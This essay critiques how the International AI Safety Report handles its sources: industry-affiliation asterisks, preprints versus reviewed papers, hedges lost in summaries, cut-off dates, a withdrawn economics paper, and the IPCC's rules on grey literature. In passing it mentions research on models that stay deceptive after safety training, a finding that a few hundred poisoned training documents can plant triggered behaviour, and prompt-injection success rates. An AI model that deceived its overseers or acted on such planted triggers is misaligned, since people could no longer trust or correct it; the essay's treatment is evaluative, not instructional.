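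The sentence mostly explains what monitoring after release involves, and a blog post can do that. But the word "often" is a claim about how many developers monitor their systems, and establishing it would take a survey of the companies or a collection of their published policies. If Stein and Dunlop rely on such a study, the report's writers should have cited it instead, whereas if they rely on their general knowledge of the industry, the post is an informed opinion.

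The same section of the 2026 edition gives a further reason for caution, warning that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, evaluate and deploy most advanced models. Monitoring takes place largely inside those companies, so outside researchers would struggle to say how common it is. The Ada Lovelace Institute also reviewed the edition before publication, and Merlin Stein, presumably the post's co-author, was an informal reviewer. They were well placed to object if the edition had misrepresented the post, but were less likely to question whether a blog post was strong enough evidence.

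The post can support the description of monitoring, but probably not the claim that it happens often. This weakness matters little, because hardly anyone disputes that software companies collect feedback, and the writers draw no conclusion about risk from the sentence. They could have fixed it by writing that developers "can" monitor their systems, or by also citing two or three system cards in which companies describe doing so. The post would be much too weak to support a claim that monitoring prevents serious harm, which would require a study that measured the harm.

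## The asterisk and the make-up of the reference list

In the February 2026 reference list, an asterisk next to a source's number means that the source comes from the AI industry. Of the four sources tested above, Anthropic's system card and Midjourney's announcement have an asterisk, while the preprint by O'Brien and colleagues and the think-tank report by Heim and his co-authors do not. Peer review doesn't explain the difference, since Bengio and colleagues cite none of the four from a journal or conference.

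The International AI Safety Report defines the asterisk in one sentence above the first reference. It marks "industry-affiliated references", meaning papers that a for-profit AI company published or that have more than half of their authors at such a company. In practice, it also marks web pages, such as Midjourney's. The asterisk appears with the reference number in the main text, so readers can see it without turning to the reference list.

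The asterisk is useful where a company has an interest in the answer. In the section on manipulation, the writers report that AI providers investigated influence campaigns that used AI and found little evidence that people widely shared the content, and that only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media counts as AI-generated. All three references for these reassuring findings have an asterisk, so a careful reader will want independent research before relying on them. But industry sources don't always favour the industry. The starred preprint *Sleeper Agents* (2024), largely by Anthropic staff, describes language models that stay deceptive even after safety training, an unfavourable result for companies that depend on such training.

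### Three versions of the definition

The asterisk dates from the interim edition, and its definition has changed twice since. In May 2024, Bengio used it to mark anything an AI company had published, and any preprint if at least 50% of its authors listed an AI company as their affiliation. In January 2025, Bengio limited the definition to for-profit AI companies and added a disclaimer that the classification relied only on the affiliations given in the publications, was "for informational purposes only", and "should not be considered exhaustive". The 2026 definition is shorter and has no disclaimer.

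| Edition | Whose documents get an asterisk | Share of authors needed | Papers the author test covers | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Any AI company's | At least 50% | Preprints | None |
| January 2025 | A for-profit AI company's | At least 50% | Preprints | For information only, not exhaustive |
| February 2026 | A for-profit AI company's | More than half | All papers | None |

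*The definition of the asterisk in the three editions.*

The most important change was dropping the word "preprint". Under the two earlier definitions, an article in a scientific journal got no asterisk even if every author worked for Google. The writers did not explain this limit. They may have thought that a journal's reviewers had already looked for the errors that a commercial interest can cause, so readers needed a warning only about unreviewed papers. If so, the early asterisk combined information about who wrote a paper and whether it had been reviewed. The 2026 definition covers only affiliation, and on a plain reading it also applies to journal articles and conference papers.

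The new threshold matters much less, because "at least 50%" and "more than half" differ only for papers with exactly half their authors at a company. Adding "for-profit" in 2025 made the definition clearer, since several research groups the Report relies on, such as Epoch AI and METR, are non-profits.

In all three versions, the writers do not define "AI company" or explain how to count an author who works at both a university and a company, which is common in this field. The reference list contains names but no affiliations, and for long author lists the writers print only the first 17 names and the last. To check whether an asterisk is correct, a reader has to open the paper and count the authors by affiliation.

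### The same paper with and without an asterisk

Comparing two cited versions of the same paper can show how the writers apply the definition. The authors are the same, so any difference in the marking must have another cause.

*An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* introduced the Vision Transformer, a method of image recognition. In the interim edition of May 2024, Bengio cited it without an asterisk, from the proceedings of ICLR 2021, a major AI conference. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited the arXiv version, which has the same twelve authors, with an asterisk. The opposite happened to *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey of how language models make things up. It had an asterisk in the interim edition, as an arXiv preprint, but not in 2026, after the journal *Computational Linguistics* had published it with the same fifteen authors.

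The 2026 list includes two versions of DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model. Reference 167 is a company report with a link to arXiv, and reference 270 is the article in *Nature*. Only reference 167 has an asterisk. DeepSeek's staff wrote both versions, so under the printed definition both entries should have one.

These slips are part of a pattern. References 1–340, 444–550 and 1385–1451 contain 514 entries, about a third of the 2026 list, and 137 of them have an asterisk. All 137 are preprints or documents that an organisation published itself. None are journal articles or conference papers, although companies publish many of both.

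The *Nature* article on AlphaFold 3, for example, has no asterisk, although Google DeepMind developed this system for predicting the structure of biological molecules with its sister company Isomorphic Labs. Two conference papers also have no asterisk. *Attention Is All You Need*, written largely at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The other paper presents Conformer, Google's speech-recognition model.

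The asterisks therefore fit the January 2025 definition, not the one printed in 2026. The writers probably shortened the note but kept marking sources as before, or reused markings from an older reference database.

A reader who trusts the 2026 definition will wrongly conclude that most of the people behind AlphaFold 3 did not work for an AI company. The damage is limited because outside experts had reviewed the company work that lacks asterisks. Leaving asterisks off system cards would have been worse. But anyone who counts asterisks to measure how much the Report depends on industry will get too low a number. The first 50 references have 33 asterisks, and marking the papers on AlphaFold 3, the transformer and Conformer would raise the count to at least 36.

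The writers may not have applied the new threshold to the list either. Reference 1429, a preprint on markets for AI regulation, has an asterisk. Its two authors are the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. If only Clark counts as a company author, the share is half, which was enough for an asterisk in 2025 but not in 2026. But Hadfield had also advised OpenAI, so the writers may have counted both authors as industry.

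### Errors and the meaning of "AI company"

Some asterisks are hard to justify under any of the definitions. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio gave one to the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, for its definition of open-source AI. The same edition cites two preprints by the same five researchers, R. Thomas McCoy and four colleagues, on how language models' training shapes their mistakes, but only the 2023 preprint has an asterisk, not the 2024 one. This is far more likely to be a clerical error, because both markings could be right only if at least three of the five worked for AI companies in 2023 and enough of them left within about a year.

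The 2026 list has similar cases. Octo, a model for controlling robots, is mainly the work of university researchers, with some co-authors from Google DeepMind. Its preprint has had an asterisk since January 2025. In their table of AI systems, Bengio and colleagues call the model "OctoAI", which is the name of an unrelated start-up, so somebody may have confused the two.

OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from scientific papers, comes largely from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. Its preprint has an asterisk in the reference list, but the preprint on OLMo 2, a language model from the same institute, does not, although the two preprints share at least three authors.

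The writers also starred a survey of British attitudes to deepfakes. One of its four authors is Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor and a senior adviser to the Report. The asterisk would be correct only if all three of her co-authors worked for AI companies, but the team carried out the survey at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. Such errors make independent research look like industry research. They are less harmful than a missing asterisk, because at worst a reader distrusts a sound source, but they make the mark less reliable.

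The report also applies the term "AI company" more broadly than it used to. A 2020 report on chip manufacturing by the consultancy McKinsey had no asterisk in the interim edition but has one in 2026. Three entries before it in the interim list, Bengio did star an announcement by Talen Energy, a power company that had sold a data centre campus. The 2026 list also stars several cybersecurity firms, including CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Zscaler and Dragos. These companies use AI in some products, but few people would call them AI companies in the sense that OpenAI is one.

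A broad reading has advantages. A cybersecurity firm that reports a rise in AI-assisted attacks also sells protection against attacks, so readers should know that the claim comes from a business. The writers could replace "AI company" with "company" in the definition. Many of these markings would then be correct, and nobody would have to decide which companies count as AI companies.

The asterisk depends on whether a for-profit company employs a paper's authors or publishes the paper, so it does not show who funded the work. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up to work on safety. The 2026 edition cites its paper on how to report tests of biological risk and gives it no asterisk. This is correct under the definition, but the developers who run such tests fund the Forum. The same problem arises with university researchers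 whose grants come from AI companies.

### What the reference list contains

The 2026 list ends at reference 1,451. It contains slightly fewer separate works, because some appear more than once. A preprint by Dan Ristea and Vasilios Mavroudis on AI hacking skills, for instance, is reference 463 under one title and 518 under another, and both entries link to the same arXiv page. (Mavroudis is in the Report's writing group.)

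The International AI Safety Report does not break down its reference list by type. The table below is a hand count of four runs of 50 consecutive entries. One run opens the list, two come from the chapter on risks, and one comes from the end of the chapter on risk management. Entries are classified by how the Report cites them. A paper cited as an arXiv publication counts as a preprint, even if a conference later accepted it, and a paper cited with a company as its publisher counts as a company document, even if the link leads to arXiv. Preprints also include papers on bioRxiv, the equivalent of arXiv for biology, and SSRN, which covers social science and law.

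| Type of source | 1–50: background | 451–500: cyberattacks | 501–550: cyberattacks and biology | 1401–1450: resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints | 22 | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Company documents and web pages | 16 | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Journal articles | 6 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Conference papers, books and book chapters | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Governments, think tanks, non-profits and others | 1 | 8 | 13 | 15 |
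| **Entries with an asterisk** | **33** | **22** | **9** | **7** |

*Types of source in four runs of 50 references from the February 2026 edition. The last row overlaps with the others.*

Industry sources are overrepresented in the first 50 references. The writers number sources in the order in which they first use them, and the first 39 all belong to one table of AI products, such as Claude, Gemini and Sora. The writers mostly cite the products' makers there, as they do with Midjourney's page, so 31 of the 39 have an asterisk. Only two of the next 11 have one. Industry sources therefore make up about two thirds of the first 50 references, compared with 27% of the 514 entries mentioned above, or 22% if the product table is excluded.

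The two runs from the risks chapter are next to each other, but references 451–500 contain seven journal articles and conference papers, while references 501–550 contain 19. Subject matter explains much of the difference. The earlier run is almost entirely about cyberattacks. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and the security firms watch attackers use their products or break into their customers' systems, and they publish what they find in threat reports. Academics mostly contribute tests of how well AI models can hack, which they post on arXiv. The later run moves on to biology and medicine, where researchers have long published in journals. Several of its articles come from *Nature Medicine* and *Science*.

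A critic could therefore use references 451–500 to argue that the Report relies on unreviewed work, and a defender could use the next 50 to argue that it doesn't, both with accurate counts. The four runs are not a random sample, so extrapolating from their averages to all 1,451 references would give a number that looks more precise than it is. A reliable figure would require counting the whole list or a random sample of it.

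A high share of journal articles does not prove that the evidence about AI is strong, either. The resilience run has 15, but at least six are about other subjects, including vaccine purchasing and tax incentives for capturing carbon, so the section has fewer reviewed studies of AI than the count suggests. The writers use such work to draw lessons from other fields, which is reasonable where little research on AI exists.

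Not everything a journal prints has been peer reviewed. Reference 1436, which the table counts as a journal article, is a two-page news story in *Science* about American research budgets in 2016. Reference 537, also from *Science*, is a one-page editorial on protein design. Conversely, the last category of source contains a blog-style commentary on legal liability, but also a synthesis report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which many more experts reviewed than would review a normal journal article. The categories describe where a document appeared, which is only a rough guide to how carefully somebody checked it.

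Treating the asterisk as a sign of missing review would be misleading. Across the four runs in the table, 129 entries have no asterisk. Of these, 58 are journal articles, conference papers or books. The other 71, more than half, are preprints or documents from governments, think tanks, non-profits and similar publishers. A policymaker who skipped the starred references to read only reviewed science would still read many sources that no journal or conference had accepted, at least in the version the writers cite.

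### Reviewed papers cited from arXiv

Some of the preprints in the table have since been peer-reviewed. Of the 22 in the first 50 references, 20 are on arXiv, and at least two of those later passed a conference's review. One is the Vision Transformer paper. The other is a 2014 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio himself, which introduced the "attention" mechanism that transformers use. ICLR accepted it in 2015. The true number is probably higher, since several of the others are robotics papers from 2024, which left more than a year to submit them to a conference before the edition's cut-off date.

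More examples come from papers that Bengio and colleagues list twice, once as a preprint and once in a reviewed version. A study of the licences on AI training data appears as an arXiv preprint (reference 57) and as an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (104). A paper on whether AI developers will run out of human-written text appears as a preprint (206) and as a paper at ICML, another large AI conference (267). A paper on the origin and ownership of training data appears as an ICML paper (105) and as an arXiv preprint (330). In each case, one part of the Report seems to rest on unreviewed work and another part on reviewed work, though both cite the same research.

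Sometimes only an earlier edition shows that a preprint has a reviewed version. *Generative Agents*, an experiment in which language models played the inhabitants of a small simulated town, is an arXiv preprint in the 2026 list. The interim edition of May 2024 had cited it from the proceedings of a computing conference. The writers replaced the better reference with a worse one, as they did with the Vision Transformer. They made the opposite change for a paper on AI-powered weapons, citing it as an arXiv preprint in the interim edition and from ICML in January 2025. The list does not seem to follow a rule about which version to prefer.

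An entry's link occasionally shows where a paper appeared when the listed place of publication does not. Reference 336 in the 2026 list, a paper on AI systems that change what their users want, has "arXiv" as its place of publication, but its link leads to the ICML 2024 proceedings in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Conversely, the writers cite several reports by Google DeepMind, the Japanese company Sakana AI and the non-profit METR under the organisation's name, with a link to arXiv. Someone who searched for "arXiv" in the place of publication would miss these reports and count reference 336 as unreviewed.

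Pointing readers to the reviewed version would not always be right, because the two versions can differ in substance, as they did for DeepSeek-R1. If a writer took a number from the preprint, the preprint is the correct source, because the number may be different or absent in the final article. A conference that accepts the final version has also not approved every sentence of the draft. The best solution is to check the claim against the reviewed version and then cite that version, but this takes a few minutes per paper, or many hours for several hundred preprints.

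An easier improvement would be a second mark for sources that, as far as the writers know, have not been peer reviewed. They already classify sources by industry affiliation, and someone has to enter each source's place of publication anyway. With two marks, readers could distinguish a company's system card from a company's article in *Nature*, and an independent preprint from an independent journal article. The new mark would sometimes be wrong, as the asterisk is, and would need updating whenever a conference accepted a marked paper. The disclaimer from January 2025 would work well with it.

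## Wording claims, handling late evidence and correcting sources

The International AI Safety Report marks AI industry sources with an asterisk, but the asterisk does not show how strong the evidence is. Readers have to judge that from the wording of each claim. In the February 2026 edition, the writers often name the kind of organisation behind a claim, describe a study's setting, note disagreements between studies, or list what researchers still do not know. Most of these warnings appear in the detailed chapters, but several are missing from the summaries, which busy policymakers are most likely to read.

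### Cyberattacks, biological risks and jobs

The section on cyberattacks contains a good example of attribution. Bengio and colleagues write that in November 2025 "one AI developer reported" that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion. The source is Anthropic's report on the misuse of its own product. Only Anthropic could examine how the attacker used its models, so it was the best available source, but nobody else can easily check the percentage. The word "reported" makes clear that the figure is the company's own. Bengio and colleagues could also have named the company, as they do in a box about developers' safeguards against biological misuse.

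The report words its claim about hackers linked to governments in much the same way. "Security analyses conducted by AI developers indicate" that such groups use AI to improve their attacks, and all four references for this claim have an asterisk.

In the sentence just before that one, the writers state without any such qualification that underground marketplaces sell AI tools and AI-generated ransomware that "lower the skill threshold for conducting attacks". They cite two unreviewed industry reports, one by Google's threat-intelligence team. Analysts can establish that a tool is for sale by finding the advertisement, but it is much harder to show that the tool enabled unskilled people to carry out attacks they would otherwise have failed at. The asterisks apply equally to both claims, so readers can't tell from them that the second is weaker.

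The writers describe the setting of a study on biological weapons carefully, but not its origin. They report that in "a recently published real-world uplift study", AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who don't, and in this one the second group had only the internet. The reference is Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but a reader who misses the asterisk could easily take the study for an independent scientific paper. The writers also don't give the number of participants or the size of the effect.

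The February report is more critical of earlier uplift studies, which found small effects or none. It warns that those studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. It does not discuss whether Anthropic's study had the same problems, though it says later in the section that larger studies are needed to confirm the newer results. The first Key Update, published four months earlier, was more cautious in one respect. It noted that many such studies lacked peer review and replication, whereas the February section does not mention peer review.

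In the section on jobs, the writers mainly present differing findings side by side without choosing between them. Two national studies, from Denmark and the United States, found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. Other researchers found that employment had fallen among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. Both findings can be true, since total employment may hold steady while firms hire fewer beginners.

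The finding about young workers comes from a Stanford Digital Economy Lab paper and a preprint on SSRN. A similar British finding comes from another SSRN preprint. None of the three has an asterisk, and the wording does not show that they are unreviewed. Economists often circulate working papers for years before a journal accepts them, so excluding such papers would have left the writers with little recent evidence. But the writers could easily have indicated the papers' status with a phrase such as "two working papers found".

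The Danish reference, by contrast, is a peer-reviewed article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, but it may not contain the result it is cited for. Its title is about the unequal adoption of ChatGPT, not employment, so the writers may have cited the wrong paper.

The wording has sometimes become more careful from one edition to the next. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that ChatGPT "had caused" a 2% drop in writing jobs on an online labour platform within four months of its release. In 2026, the writers gave the same figure but wrote only that the jobs "declined". The change is small, because they still presented the figure as an example of AI's impact on particular occupations, but a reader of that sentence alone will no longer take the cause as settled.

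### How hedges disappear in the summaries

The 2026 edition opens with an executive summary, and each section in its chapters opens with a box of "Key information". Neither has reference numbers or asterisks, so the wording is the only sign of where a claim comes from. In several cases, the writers dropped the attribution or made the claim stronger when they shortened it.

| Claim | Wording in the section | Wording in a summary | Source |
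|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker automated most of an intrusion | "one AI developer reported" | "At least one real-world incident has involved" such methods | Company report |
| State-linked hackers use AI | AI developers' analyses "indicate" it | "strong evidence" | Company reports |
| An AI system found 77% of software flaws | Flaws "introduced by the competition organisers" | Flaws "present in real software" | Government web page and preprint |
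| AI affects junior workers more | "Some studies also suggest" it | "multiple other studies found" falling employment | Working paper and preprints |

*How the wording of four claims differs between the chapters and summaries of the February 2026 edition.*

The change to the 77% figure is the most serious because it alters the meaning. DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems searched real programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, so they could calculate what share a system found. They could not have calculated a share of all the flaws in those programs, because nobody knows the total.

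The Key information box adds that the result placed the AI agent in the top 5% of more than 400 "mostly human" teams. This ranking does not appear in the section itself, where the writers describe the DARPA finalists as using AI systems, so it may come from a different contest. An expert reviewer who knew the DARPA contest could have noticed the problem, but a policymaker would have no reason to doubt the sentence.

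The claim about "strong evidence" is easier to defend. Several companies have watched attackers use their products, and together their reports are good evidence that this happens. The reports are much weaker evidence that AI has made attacks more frequent or more harmful. In the same box, the writers say that AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks is uncertain.

Other summaries keep their hedges. On the page of key developments, the writers attribute the claim that hackers use AI to "security analyses by AI companies", and in the executive summary they mention only "some signs" of falling demand for early-career workers. These hedges are short, so lack of space doesn't explain why similar ones are missing elsewhere.

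### "Likely" without a scale

The writers also use probability terms. In a table of cyber threats, they judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. For phishing, they say that the task is clearly within AI's abilities and that several sources report attackers using AI. For influence operations, they give only the second reason. They therefore seem to use the stronger term when they have more support for the claim.

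But readers cannot tell how much stronger it is. The IPCC ties such words to ranges of probability, while the 2026 edition does not define them in its Introduction or beside the table. Earlier editions do not seem to have defined a confidence scale either. One adviser may read "likely" as slightly better than even odds and another as near certainty.

The same table has a column headed "Confirmed use of AI systems in real operations". For phishing and deepfakes, the writers support that heading with quotations from CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Fortinet. Microsoft's is much more tentative than the heading, saying only that an escalation "may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI". Because the writers quote Microsoft directly, readers can see the mismatch.

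### Evidence gaps

Each section on a risk in the 2026 edition has a passage headed "Evidence gaps". The one on cyberattacks has the chapter's clearest warning about sources. Bengio and colleagues explain that most evidence on attackers' use of AI comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely show whether AI caused a trend. They also note that standard tests may overstate a model's hacking skills if the answers were in its training data, or understate them if the testers fail to bring out its full abilities.

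The International AI Safety Report notes that some results on biological risks are withheld because they are sensitive, and that it is unclear whether existing tests over- or underestimate the danger. Its passage on jobs explains that most studies measure how exposed an occupation is to AI because there is little data on who uses it. Readers of these passages will treat the earlier claims more cautiously.

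The gaps come near the end of each section, several pages after some of the claims they affect, so readers have to match each gap to the right claim themselves. The statement about underground marketplaces, for instance, has no pointer to the later warning about threat reports. The gaps are also mostly research that has not been done yet. Knowing this helps scientists and funders, but a policymaker may more urgently need to know that a particular study is weak.

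The 2026 report omits a useful warning from the January 2025 edition. In the 2025 section on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which nobody can control an AI system any longer, Bengio wrote that evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable because "economic incentives may bias the evidence" that companies collect about their own systems. The corresponding 2026 passage covers threat modelling and the difficulty of setting risk thresholds, but not companies' incentives. Readers can tell from an asterisk that a company was involved, but they no longer get the 2025 explanation of why that matters.

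### Cut-off dates

The two full editions describe their time limits differently. The January 2025 edition gives the date its writing period ended, 5 December 2024. The 2026 edition instead limits sources by publication date, drawing on evidence "published before December 2025", about two months before it came out.

At least one source seems to have missed the 2026 limit. Reference 12, DeepSeek's paper on its model DeepSeek-V3.2, dates from December 2025 according to the first four digits of its arXiv number, which give the year and month. It was therefore at least slightly late, unless DeepSeek had already published it elsewhere. This matters little, because the report cites the paper only as an example of a language model in its table of AI products. The writers probably updated the table shortly before publication and did not consider whether the limit applied to product names.

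The limit is hard to check for most other sources because the reference list gives only the year, and even that can be misleading. Reference 508, a journal article on attacks that corrupt the information an AI system relies on, is dated 2026. Its identifier contains the year 2025, so the journal had probably put it online by then and assigned it to a later issue. Reference 515 comes from the proceedings of a 2026 security symposium that normally takes place in May, three months after the edition came out, so the writers must have seen the paper before the event. Both sources may well have been available in time, but a reader cannot confirm this from the list.

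### The Chair's note on o3

Soon after the writers had finished the January 2025 edition, OpenAI announced the first test results of o3, a model it had not yet released. o3 scored much higher than earlier models on difficult tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. If Bengio had ignored these results, the edition would have been out of date when it was published. He added a two-page "Chair's note" before the key findings instead of rewriting the chapters. The contents page lists the note as an update on advances after the writing of the report.

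Bengio called the scores "early test results" and wrote that o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts on some of the tests. He added that there was no public information about how the model performed in the real world, particularly on open-ended tasks, no evidence yet of its practical impact, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. According to the caption under a chart of the scores, some recent models, including o3, had benefited from extra computing power during the tests and from better supporting software. The scores therefore do not reflect differences between the models alone.

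He also acknowledged that, on one test of abstract reasoning, o3 achieved a result that many experts, "including myself", had thought out of reach until recently. This suggests that the forecasts of the experts who wrote the edition may also have been too cautious.

The note does not mention OpenAI's commercial interest in the results. The sources listed under the chart include OpenAI and people who made some of the tests, so OpenAI may not have been the only source for every score. Readers cannot tell from the note which scores people outside OpenAI had checked. For an unreleased model, that information would have been at least as useful as the caveat about real-world tasks.

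Bengio drew fairly strong conclusions from this evidence, writing that progress might stay fast or even accelerate and that readers should bear o3 in mind when they read the edition's risk assessments. He listed cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use as areas this progress could affect. He also mentioned DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as a sign that the cost of such models was falling. These points are reasonable because he phrased them as possibilities and kept them apart from the text that the other experts had reviewed, so readers who distrust the o3 results can skip the note and still use the chapters.

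The 2026 edition has no comparable note. Important evidence that appeared between December 2025 and the edition's release had to be left for a later publication or, like DeepSeek's paper, added to the list without explanation.

### Newer evidence in the Key Updates

Key Updates let the writers report new evidence without revising a full edition. The Second Key Update, published in November 2025, covers changes in technical safeguards and risk management since January. It refers back to the first Key Update for new evidence about capabilities and leaves society's resilience to the 2026 edition. The text of the January 2025 edition stays the same, so someone who downloads it will find nothing to show which parts are out of date.

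The updates can include new research quickly. One highlight of the second update is that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour. The source is probably an October 2025 preprint, listed as reference 509 in the 2026 edition. If so, the finding went from arXiv to an official publication in under two months, too soon for other researchers to have repeated the experiment. In the main text, the writers say only that "recent research" "suggests" such attacks could be cheap. The highlight states the finding more plainly, without a reference or any caution about the single study behind it.

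Attribution also gets lost, as it does in the full edition. In the main text, the writers describe the success rates of prompt injection as figures "reported by AI developers". In the highlights, they give the same figure but write that "tests show" attackers can still get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. A reader of the highlights would not learn that the figure came from the companies whose models were tested.

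### When a cited preprint changes

The expert reviews and citation checks take place before the report's publication. Later changes to a source matter more for preprints than for journal articles, because authors can revise a preprint at any time, publish it elsewhere or withdraw it.

A revised preprint can cause confusion even before an edition appears. References 463 and 518 in the 2026 edition link to the same arXiv page but describe different versions of the paper. The older entry gives the title *Benchmarking OpenAI o1 in Cyber Security*, the year 2024 and three authors, while the newer one gives *HonestCyberEval*, 2025 and two authors. The links contain no version number, so both open the latest text. If the revision removed a result, a reader who follows the older entry will have to look through the paper's history to find it.

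The writers could avoid this by adding the version number to the link, since arXiv keeps earlier versions. Web pages are a harder problem because the list gives no access dates, and a company can change a product page without leaving a public record of the old one.

The report can also fail to replace a working paper with its published version. The economist David Autor and three co-authors studied where new kinds of work come from. Bengio and colleagues cite the study both as a 2022 working paper (reference 766) and as a 2024 article in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* (772). Both references are in the section on jobs, where a reader could mistake them for two independent studies. Autor was one of the edition's informal reviewers, but the duplicate remained.

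Withdrawal is the most serious change. In an economics paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 of its scientists in random order. Researchers using the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, and patent filings rose by 39%. Such a large randomised experiment would have been excellent evidence, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned the paper in May 2025.

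The January 2025 edition may have relied on Toner-Rodgers's paper. In the section on jobs, Bengio referred to "recently observed large productivity impacts of narrow AI systems on scientific discovery" and cited reference 713. The description closely fits the paper, but it is unconfirmed that reference 713 is the same work. Toner-Rodgers posted the arXiv version on 24 December 2024, nearly three weeks after the writing period ended, so the writers would have needed an earlier draft.

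Whatever the source, Bengio hedged only the prediction. He wrote that there was "some suggestive evidence" that general-purpose AI "could potentially" extend these gains to other research, but he treated the gains themselves as something researchers had already observed. A reader would therefore have doubted the forecast but not the study.

The six indicators of a high-quality source would not have revealed the problem here, because none of them covers access to the data or replication. Journal reviewers might have missed it too, since they often do not see the raw data.

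The section on jobs in the 2026 edition does not repeat the claim about scientific discovery or cite Toner-Rodgers. The writers do not explain the change. They may have dropped the claim because they learned of a problem with the source, or because they rewrote and shortened the section.

Readers who check the preprint themselves may also miss its withdrawal. IDEAS, an online index of economics papers, lists Toner-Rodgers's paper as "revised May 2025" without giving a reason, and still displays its findings. It probably says "revised" because arXiv records a withdrawal as a new version of a paper. Someone who checked only the index would think the author had improved the paper.

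Neither full edition of the Report seems to have a public list of errata, and the recommended citations include a series number but no version number. In January 2025, readers could send questions about the content to the Scientific Lead as well as the secretariat. The 2026 edition gives only the secretariat's address, for all enquiries. A reader can report a mistake, but other readers have no obvious way to find out whether anybody corrected it. A dated list of corrections on the Report's website would solve this, and the writers could also use it to warn readers about withdrawn sources before the next edition.

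## How other scientific assessments treat unreviewed sources

The principles for the International AI Safety Report draw on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. In 2007 the IPCC published a false prediction that came from an unreviewed source, and it later tightened its rules. A newer UN body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers much the same subject as the Report, but its first publication contains no rule on sources.

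### The IPCC's literature procedure

The IPCC (2013) says that its authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature "if available", but may also use conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry, research institutions and other organisations. Authors who use these sources have an "extra responsibility" to ensure that the sources are sound. The rule is in a one-page annex to the IPCC's general procedures, and an IPCC (2024) fact sheet still refers readers to it.

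The IPCC counts conference proceedings as grey literature because it wrote this rule for a field in which journals do most of the reviewing. An AI assessment that copied the rule would treat a reviewed NeurIPS paper as grey literature.

Unlike the Report's rule, the annex bans some types of source outright. Authors may not cite blogs, social networking sites, broadcast media or scientific results shared with them privately. Newspapers and magazines are "in general" not valid sources of scientific information, which allows exceptions.

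The IPCC also makes specific people responsible for checking sources. Each chapter's authors should review the quality and validity of every source before they use it, and the chapter's Coordinating Lead Authors must ensure that they follow the annex. Each chapter also has two to four Review Editors, who do not draft it but advise on applying the rules. The Report's principles do not specifically assign anyone to check sources.

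An IPCC author who wants to cite a document that is not publicly or commercially available has to send a copy to the support staff. Reviewers can then ask to see it. The secretariat keeps the copy after publication, in case somebody later alleges an error.

The same rules cover papers that a journal is still considering, so a draft chapter can cite a manuscript before it is accepted. The final version may not cite it, though. For the Sixth Assessment Report, the cut-off for acceptance fell about one to three months before the authors completed the final draft, according to a fact sheet by the IPCC (2021).

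*Peer Review* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, points out that journals have already reviewed most of the literature the IPCC uses. The IPCC then puts its own drafts through review. Experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft, and governments and experts have at least eight weeks to comment on the second. Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses.

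IPCC authors also use fixed terms for certainty. Under the guidance for the Fifth Assessment Report, confidence ranges from "very low" to "very high", depending on how good the evidence is and how closely it agrees. Separate likelihood terms stand for probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors can therefore include a finding from a few weak studies and label it "low confidence".

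### The Himalayan glacier error

In 2007, the IPCC's working group on the impacts of climate change wrote in its chapter on Asia that if the Earth kept warming at the current rate, the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner was "very high". The largest of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not have melted in under three decades.

The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental organisation WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*. The article reported the view of the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain. Science 2.0, a science website, describes the magazine's claim as speculation. The UN assessment had thus included a date that no published study supported.

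Reviewers questioned the passage. The Japanese government asked how certain the statement was, and an expert reviewer pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the Karakoram, at the western end of the region, were growing. The authors kept the date anyway. Checking the WWF report's reference would have shown that the date came from a magazine article.

The IPCC acknowledged the mistake in January 2010, almost three years after the assessment came out. It said the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and that the authors had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence. Its broader conclusion that the glaciers were losing mass did not depend on the date. The IPCC already had rules for unreviewed sources in 2007, so stricter wording would not necessarily have prevented the error unless somebody also checked the source.

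### What the 2010 review changed

UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked for an independent review after errors emerged in the IPCC's 2007 assessment, according to the Pembina Institute's *External review affirms quality of UN-backed climate research, suggests changes* (2010). The InterAcademy Council (2010), a group of national science academies, did the review in about four months under a $950,000 contract.

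In its summary of the review, the InterAcademy Council described grey literature as often relevant and appropriate, and it did not tell the IPCC to stop using it. It blamed the problems on vague guidelines and on authors who did not follow them. The Council recommended more specific guidance, a list of unacceptable types of source, and strict enforcement to ensure that unreviewed literature is flagged. It also found that each of the IPCC's working groups used a different variation of the uncertainty terms.

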